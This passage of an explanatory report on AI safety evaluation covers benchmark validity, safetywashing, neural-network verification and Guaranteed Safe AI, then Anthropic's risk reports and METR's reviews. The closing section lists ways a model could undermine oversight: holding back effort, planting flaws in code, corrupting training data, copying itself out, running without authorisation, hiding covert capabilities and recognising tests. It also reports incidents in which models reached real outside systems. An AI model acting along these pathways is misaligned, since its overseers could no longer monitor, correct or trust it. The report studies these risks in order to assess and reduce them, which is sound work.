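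Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items. Two numbers still predicted better than one every time, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from about 75% to 76%. The audit is therefore strong evidence that copyright requests should be scored separately from the other requests, but much weaker evidence that direct and contextual requests measure different things. They accept that it does not establish two separate constructs.

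Their second test compared models from different developers. If only a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests determines the results, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, matching them by overall score, and found 13 items on which the two groups differed more than chance would explain. When they matched the models separately for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained.

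Averaging can produce this pattern. Two models may have the same overall score because one is strong on copyright and the other on contextual requests, and they will then differ on many individual items. But matching within each type of request could also hide real differences between the companies, so the result doesn't rule them out.

For these 81 models and HELM Safety's judges, a higher HarmBench score does not mean that a model has more of a single attribute. The score may still be a useful summary, just as a total mark in mathematics and history can summarize a student's results without measuring one ability. But it can't show which of two models with similar scores is more likely to refuse a request about weapons.

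Stewart and colleagues did not test Borsboom's second condition, that the attribute causes the scores. Interpretability research could help test it. If researchers could strengthen or weaken whatever makes a model refuse, they could see whether its HarmBench score changed as expected.

### How common these problems are

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 38% grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard. In 68% of the benchmarks, the tests consisted of isolated single-turn exchanges, although people often approach a harmful request over several messages. Most benchmarks (79%) relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench for combining very different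 harms into one success rate.

They also point out that refusal rates ignore how often people make each kind of request. They suggest a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In the paper's data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm made up about 0.05% of real conversations and sexual content about 5.9%. The formula gives one unrefused request in about 91,000 conversations for self-harm and one in about 110 for sexual content. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs. Exposure is still not the same as risk, because one bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage than many sexual stories.

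Capability benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, for example of "harmlessness". About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% compared models using statistical tests or uncertainty estimates, which are needed to tell whether a one-point lead is due to chance.

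*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 popular benchmarks. It recommends reporting capability, behaviour under attack and company disclosures separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

### The safetywashing test

A safety score may also rise simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the title term as presenting such gains as progress on safety, and they propose a way to detect it. They combine each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score. They then calculate how closely a safety benchmark's ranking of the models matches their ranking by capability.

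Suppose five models have these ranks, with 1 the best:

| Model | Capability | Safety benchmark A | Safety benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For benchmark A, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For benchmark B, they add up to 26, so ρ = −0.3. A company could improve its score on A just by training a more capable model, but this would probably not raise its score on B.

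Ren and colleagues tested dozens of models and found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion, got worse as capability rose.

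HarmBench did well on this test. Under three kinds of attack, its correlations with capability ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack. Several of HarmBench's creators also worked on *Safetywashing*, but the result fits their earlier decision to count attempts at harm even when they fail. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark valid. A benchmark that gave models random scores would also pass. HarmBench's scores are largely independent of capability, but they still combine copyright violations with weapons-related harms.

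### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). If two benchmarks measure the same aspect of safety, they should rank models similarly, but the correlations between them were often weak. The benchmarks may be faulty, or their creators may have meant different things by the same word.

BBQ is meant to measure bias, but accuracy on it correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy makes up a fifth of HELM Safety's overall score, and Desai and colleagues add that it is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

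*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools. The benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. But it was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour by other agents. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a small model like this one may score better because it is incompetent. HarmBench's rule for text requests is meant to prevent this.

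R-Judge has a more basic flaw in its main score, F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe records caught. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues also show that these correlations can be unstable. The ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with a general knowledge test across nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models. A verdict of safetywashing based on a small group of models may therefore not hold for a larger one.

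### Whether safety should rise with capability

A high correlation with capability does not have to count against a safety benchmark. A model that converts drug doses more accurately will harm fewer patients, and a car that recognises pedestrians better will hit fewer of them. Engineers who define safety as acceptable risk would count both as improvements in safety, whatever caused them.

Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, and that if a benchmark measures a real safety property, a high correlation with capabilities means the property will probably improve as models do. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. This is sensible advice about where to spend effort, but it doesn't show that the benchmark fails to measure safety. They go too far when they treat a high correlation as a sign that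 a benchmark "likely measures capabilities" instead.

They argue more convincingly that capable models shouldn't be assumed to be safer overall, because the same knowledge that prevents accidents can help an attacker. One benchmark tests for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and gives models that know less a higher safety score. The correlations between these scores and capability ranged from −0.81 to −0.88. This result is almost inevitable, since the benchmark penalises knowledge, but it does show that one kind of safety can improve while another gets worse.

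How much the correlation matters depends on the claim. A hospital choosing a dose converter needs to know how many errors reach patients and has no reason to care whether safety research or a larger model reduced them. A company that says its safety work has made a model safer should compare that model with others of similar capability. Such comparisons can reveal differences in safety scores, as Wang and colleagues found for models from different developers with similar knowledge scores.

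### What benchmark developers say

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (November 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks in universities and companies. The developers hoped their benchmarks would help people compare models and hold companies to account, but often didn't know whether anyone used them. Those in industry based their own safety decisions on red teaming, user logs and feedback, which they could keep up to date, rather than on published benchmarks.

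One developer said it was hard to get clinical psychiatrists to agree on which answers about mental health were harmful, even after training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Some interviewees regarded such disagreement as a flaw to fix. Others thought a benchmark should record it, because people in different places have different ideas of harm.

All five developers knew that benchmarks go out of date, for example when test questions leak into training data or new kinds of harmful content appear. Only one regularly updated a published benchmark. The others cited the cost and said they had seen no sign that people wanted an update. Five volunteers, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the field, but their account helps explain why old benchmarks stay in use. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation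 of Language Models (HELM)*.

Internal tests may be more relevant than public benchmarks, but outsiders can rarely check them. Anyone can at least see a public benchmark's questions and rerun the test.

### What a passing score can support

A failure on HarmBench is fairly easy to interpret. If a model writes working instructions for a crime, it is capable of doing so and its safeguards did not stop it. A pass shows only that the benchmark's judges thought the model refused a specific wording of a specific request.

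Extending that result to other requests takes further assumptions. Suppose a model passes all 100 items of a benchmark, and the items are a random sample of the dangerous requests it will receive. The perfect score would not comfortably rule out a 3% failure rate, because a model that fails that often would still have about a 5% chance of passing every item. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests could give 30,000 harmful answers. Benchmark items are also not a random sample, since researchers choose them and attackers look for whatever the researchers missed. A model that classifies a prompt as a likely test may also behave differently in use.

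A good HarmBench score can support a narrow claim, such as that a model refuses direct requests for help with cybercrime more often than its predecessor. The developer should report that category separately, give the uncertainty, and say whether the test included attacks. To claim that the model is safe to release, the developer would also need evidence about who will use it, what they will ask, how much harm a wrong answer could do, and what other safeguards exist.

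## Guaranteed Safe AI and proofs of safety

A mathematical proof, unlike a benchmark, can cover every input in a defined set, including those nobody has tried. Researchers can already prove simple properties of small neural networks, and some want developers of powerful AI systems to prove that the chance of unacceptable harm is low.

### Local robustness

The simplest property that researchers commonly prove is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change a model's answer. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

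f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, often the largest change to any single number in the input. If ε is 2/255, each colour value in a photograph can rise or fall by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. With five possible settings for each, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ variants, too many to test them all.

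A *verifier* instead calculates limits on what the network can output. Suppose an input x varies between −1 and 1, and a classifier keeps its answer as long as this margin is positive:

m = max(0, x) − x + 0.5

The first term is at least 0 and x is at most 1, so m is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This limit is too low to prove robustness, because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The verifier splits the range at x = 0. If x is 0 or more, the first two terms cancel and m is 0.5. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and m is more than 0.5. The margin is positive either way, so the classifier is robust. Researchers call this method *branch and bound*. It can become very slow for large networks, because each split can double the number of cases. Programs that compute abductive explanations use similar tools.

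*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the network's insides. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the classifier f with a new one, g, which returns the answer that f gives most often when random noise is added to the input. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and f gives its most common answer with probability p above 1/2, then g's answer can't change within a distance of

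R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a distance of 1 could change one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

This works for networks of any size, but the guarantee covers g, not the original network. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tight estimate typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. Developers usually also have to train the network on noisy data, which can make it less accurate on clean data.

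### How far verification scales

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe this year's 13 tools and their results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks included aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 13,000 parameters and an image classifier with 138 million. Architecture matters as well as size, and transformers are hard to verify. The competition's vision transformers therefore had only two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of images correctly.

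Verification can also run out of time on modest networks. In tests for one of the benchmarks, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds per photograph at ε = 2/255.

| Network | Correct | Proved correct and robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The unresolved photographs might or might not be robust, so the true share of robust photographs is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so the results can't show which network is more robust.

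Verifiers can have bugs too. The organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from one early-stage tool, and one from the winning tool. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that existing techniques for verifying neural networks cannot rule out faults in the software that runs the networks.

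Formal verification is mostly not yet possible for language models. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the tools so far work only on small networks, and most defences for language models have no provable guarantees. The paper predicts that researchers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns chatbots, but its networks have only about 4,000 parameters. One of these networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for known rewordings, so it may not cover a new rewording.

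A perfect local robustness score would not establish safety. A car's vision system that always outputs "no pedestrian" is locally robust at every input and for every ε. Requiring correct outputs as well would exclude this system, but the proof would still cover only small changes to particular pictures. The car could also recognise a pedestrian but fail to brake in time, and a proof that rules this out has to describe the road as well as the network.

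### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in AI systems that could do serious damage. They want such systems to carry a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
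- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which shows how far the system meets the specification in the world model

In the framework's notation, π is the system's policy for choosing actions, m is the world model, and ψ(π, m) is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system avoids unacceptable harm. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

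A simple example is a car that steers itself along a lane. In the world model, the steering halves the car's distance from the centre of the lane every second, and wind then pushes the car by up to 0.2 metres either way. The specification requires the car to stay within 0.5 metres of the centre. If the car is at most 0.4 metres off centre now, it will be at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 metres off a second later. The same argument applies to every later second, so a car that starts within 0.4 metres of the centre always meets the specification.

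The steering could come from a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that the network always corrects the car this well. People do need to understand the world model and the specification, because the guarantee depends on both. Dalrymple and colleagues think this will often be easier than understanding the AI system, though they accept that researchers will have to check this for each domain. In chess, for example, the rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well.

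### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-generated causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
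| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also guided by internal states |
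| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. A fixed benchmark such as HarmBench only reaches Level 2. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues reach Level 9, but they bound a network's accuracy, not the harm it could do. A high level can also be easy to reach if the specification requires little. Local robustness arguably needs no world model, because it is not a claim about the world.

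One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using stricter models for a car's sensors, for instance, than for its dealings with people.

In the Guaranteed Safe AI plan for self-driving cars, the specification is a "rulebook" that ranks rules, so that avoiding a pedestrian could take priority over staying in the lane. The world model covers a set of driving scenarios, including the road, the weather, other vehicles and people nearby. Experts write some of it, and the rest comes from data. Because the real road may not match any of these scenarios, a monitor checks the model's assumptions while the car drives. If they are about to fail, a backup system takes over. The backup only has to meet a smaller set of core safety rules, and its world model assumes less about the road.

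### When the world model is wrong

The proof in the lane example depends on an assumption about the wind. If gusts can push the car by 0.3 metres, one gust could take it from 0.4 to 0.5 metres off centre, and a second could take it to 0.55, outside the permitted range. The proof would still be mathematically valid, but it would not apply to a road with such gusts.

Suppose a verifier proves that a system has at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing serious harm if the world model is right, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is wrong. The proof says nothing about that case, so the bound has to assume the worst:

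P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The overall guarantee is only that the chance of failure is at most about 1 in 100. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would halve this figure, but a proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it.

The true risk may be much lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Developers could lower the bound with a monitor like the one in the car. If the monitor and backup prevented harm in 99% of the cases where the model was wrong, the bound would fall to about 1 in 10,000. But developers would need separate evidence for that 99%, and a monitor may miss a problem that its designers did not foresee.

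Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A specification proved for n steps then holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99% for 100 steps and 90% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving some systems for a limited period and verifying them again before they continue.

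Learned world models are especially likely to be wrong about rare situations. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but forklifts use that route and the robot has not seen them there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified and update its confidence as the robot learns. This would help, but current estimates of a model's error often assume the robot will keep meeting the same kinds of situation.

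Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include uncertainty about itself. Engineers could allow for gusts of up to 0.3 metres, find that the lane proof fails, and strengthen the steering until it removes three-quarters of the car's deviation each second. The new limit would be 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 metres, and the proof would work again. This deals with uncertainty about wind strength, but not with a burst tyre that nobody included in the model. The 1 in 100 figure has the same problem, because someone has to estimate how likely the model is to leave out something important.

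### Modelling people and defining harm

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model of people. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can allow for a range of behaviour instead of predicting what people will do, as long as the proof holds for the whole range. The lane example treats wind the same way. A model might let a pedestrian run in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. Someone 6 metres from the car's path then can't reach it for two seconds, so the car is safe if it can pass or stop within that time. Allowing for a wider range of behaviour makes the guarantee more reliable but the car less useful. If the model allowed for sprinters at 10 metres a second, the car would have only 0.6 seconds and might have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

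Biology is harder because it often has no simple limit like a top running speed. Dalrymple and colleagues propose screening orders for synthetic DNA to reject sequences that could help make a pathogen or toxin. This would require a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens is more realistic, but the proof wouldn't cover unknown ones.

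They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, it must be possible to build accurate world models. This does not show that people could audit such a model. Proving safety is also harder than attacking, because a proof has to rule out every harmful plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. They reply more generally that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. The assumptions may still be false, but being able to examine them is an advantage over relying on an unexplained test score.

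Specifications raise a similar difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could specify something easier to measure, but a capable system might meet that specification and still cause harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formal definition of harm as a starting point. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level, and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose refusing a loan leaves an applicant with a wellbeing of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and granting it would have led to 0.6. The refusal harms her if the default is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3. The definition makes disagreement about harm precise, but someone still has to choose the default.

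Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal, and that AI could help people find gaps in a specification. The behaviour of a whole system can also be easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can fully define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Such specifications work well for physical accidents but much less well for bad advice or unfair treatment.

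Even a correct proof about software may not protect the machine that runs it. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Two of the paper's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, want to extend proofs to the hardware, starting with simple sensors and chips that would reveal tampering. This would close some gaps, but the proofs would then depend on a model of the hardware's physics.

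### What people have built since 2024

In 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the resulting report, concludes that current methods of quantitative and formal verification can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Three researchers who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* helped plan the report, so this conclusion didn't come from opponents of the approach. The transformers in the 2026 competition were small, which suggests that the conclusion still holds.

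The most direct attempt to carry out the proposal is a £59 million programme by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described in its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for "gatekeepers" that would let an AI system act only after verification.

The programme changed course in November 2025. It had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing world models and proofs. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple concluded that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, writes that timely international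 agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These goals are valuable, but most involve using AI to secure other systems and would not guarantee the behaviour of the AI itself.

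### Proofs written by AI

AI makes proofs much easier to produce, and people don't have to trust the AI that wrote them because a small program can check every step. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that this checker would take a few hundred lines of code. People can rely on a proof that is far too long for anyone to read, as long as they trust the checker and the axioms the proof starts from.

AI can also build the verification tools. The verifier Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. Its developers made it by "vibe coding", which means having AI write code from instructions in ordinary language. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the main track, but competition results can miss bugs. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope eventually to require every verifier to supply a checkable proof when it reports that a network meets its specification.

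Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. Song and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Suppose a firewall's specification requires only that no unauthorised message may pass. A firewall that blocks everything satisfies it. Requiring that every authorised message must also pass rules out that firewall, but if the specification counts any message with a valid password as authorised, an attacker with a stolen password can still get through. An AI could prove that the firewall meets this specification, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

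Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that show people hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. AI can suggest these, but under Ammann's plan, people decide which risks are acceptable. The programme is funding research on how the people affected could take part in these decisions. Anyone who relies on a proof also needs evidence that it applies to the system in use, not an earlier version.

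## Anthropic's risk reports and safety as a reviewed argument

A benchmark score or a proof supports only part of a claim that a system is safe. Someone still has to connect the evidence to how people use the system and explain why that evidence is enough. Engineers call this a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published documents similar to safety cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of them and has sometimes accepted a conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate.

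### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain adopted the idea in regulations in 1992. The operator has to show why the installation is safe, and the regulator decides whether the argument is good enough.

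A hospital could make a small safety case for the dose converter discussed earlier:

- *Claim*: at most 20 wrong doses reach patients in every million conversions.
- *Evidence*: on a sample of the hospital's own orders, the converter makes about 1,000 errors per million. In a trial with planted errors, pharmacists catch 99% of them.
- *Argument*: pharmacists will miss 1% of the 1,000 errors, which is 10, as long as future orders resemble the sample and real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

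A critic can accept all this evidence and still reject the argument, because the planted errors may have been more obvious than real ones. If pharmacists catch only 90% of real errors, 100 wrong doses will reach patients.

A test score is one piece of evidence in a safety case. A proof can be another, but the case must also include reasons to accept the proof's assumptions. Readers must use judgement to decide whether the whole case is convincing, so it needs a critical reader.

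Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. The people responsible for it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record.

### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks, called for an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain level of capability. No model had reached that level, but as practice, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

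Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that it had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. Anthropic was only describing how high it thought the risk was. In this respect, a risk report differs from an offshore safety case, which a regulator can reject.

Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. They did not think this was enough, so they also examined nine specific ways sabotage could happen.

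METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades 16 claims for the quality of their reasoning and, in most cases, their evidence. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR found no flaw serious enough to overturn the report's conclusion.

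METR's main disagreement was about what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. A model might need to write out a plan for complicated sabotage, but it could have a simple bad aim, or recognise a test, without writing anything about it. Anthropic's evaluations might then miss the problem.

METR also objected to some individual inferences. For example, Anthropic had cited how easy it was to manipulate Opus 4 with malicious prompts as a sign of limited ability. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about how reliably the model could do complex tasks. It also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which findings would change the conclusion.

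The review process improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had revised its argument.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again rating the risk "very low but not negligible". The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeated this rating in a broader assessment of the company's activities, which included its use of internal-only models. The *Risk Report* also rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk that a model would help someone create a new kind of chemical or biological weapon as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

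One argument in the pilot was already becoming weaker as models improved. Opus 4 had often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. Opus 4.6 was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

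The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable overall was an internal model called Model 2, followed closely by Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

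Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The company disclosed three cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the search had missed.

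The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated that model's risk in February without knowing about the incident. It shows that a lack of known incidents may reflect an incomplete search, although it was not the kind of sabotage that the rating mainly concerned. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

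The brokerage Webull reports that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support a "very low" rating, but chose the more cautious one because it was uncertain. The change was sensible, but it means the rating did not follow from the report's arguments alone.

### How the August report breaks down the risk

The section on misalignment concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic considers eight pathways, which fall into four pairs:

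- *Safety research*: the model holds back effort across many tasks, or undermines particular projects.
- *Future models*: it plants flaws in code, or corrupts training data.
- *Loss of control*: it copies itself to outside computers, or keeps running inside the company without authorisation.
- *Other organisations*: it undermines research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

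The quantity of interest is the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered

The first two parts cover only misalignment that arises by accident. Anthropic divides the first part into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, the expected harm is roughly the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, times the chance that safeguards fail.

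| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, in some situations only | Low when combined with the next column | Low when combined with the previous column | Low |

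Some of the evidence behind these ratings comes from measurement, such as tests of a model's abilities and counts of how often Anthropic's monitors catch bad behaviour in test cases. But nobody can count unknown misalignment, so the second and third rows depend on judgement. The claim that the eight pathways are sufficient also depends on judgement, and rests largely on Anthropic having looked carefully for others.

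For the second row, Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models are severely misaligned in most situations. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make this "unlikely" in its view. Experiments in deliberately producing misaligned models and details of how it trained the current ones each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines the four judgements into "very unlikely".

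This is reasonable if the reasons are largely independent, but they all depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If a model did have them, its good test results would be weak evidence, and the safeguards would be more likely to fail. The absence of serious incidents with earlier models would also be weak evidence if those models had the same ability.

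Made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the claim about covert capabilities has a 95% chance of being true. If it is true, the chance of severe misalignment is 1 in 100, and safeguards miss it 1 time in 10. If it is false, the chances are 1 in 5 and 9 in 10. The probability of severe misalignment that gets past the safeguards is then

0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01

Someone who assumed the first claim was true would calculate a risk of 0.001, a tenth of the true figure, because about nine-tenths of the risk comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false. The first limitation Anthropic lists, rightly, is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Another is that the models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

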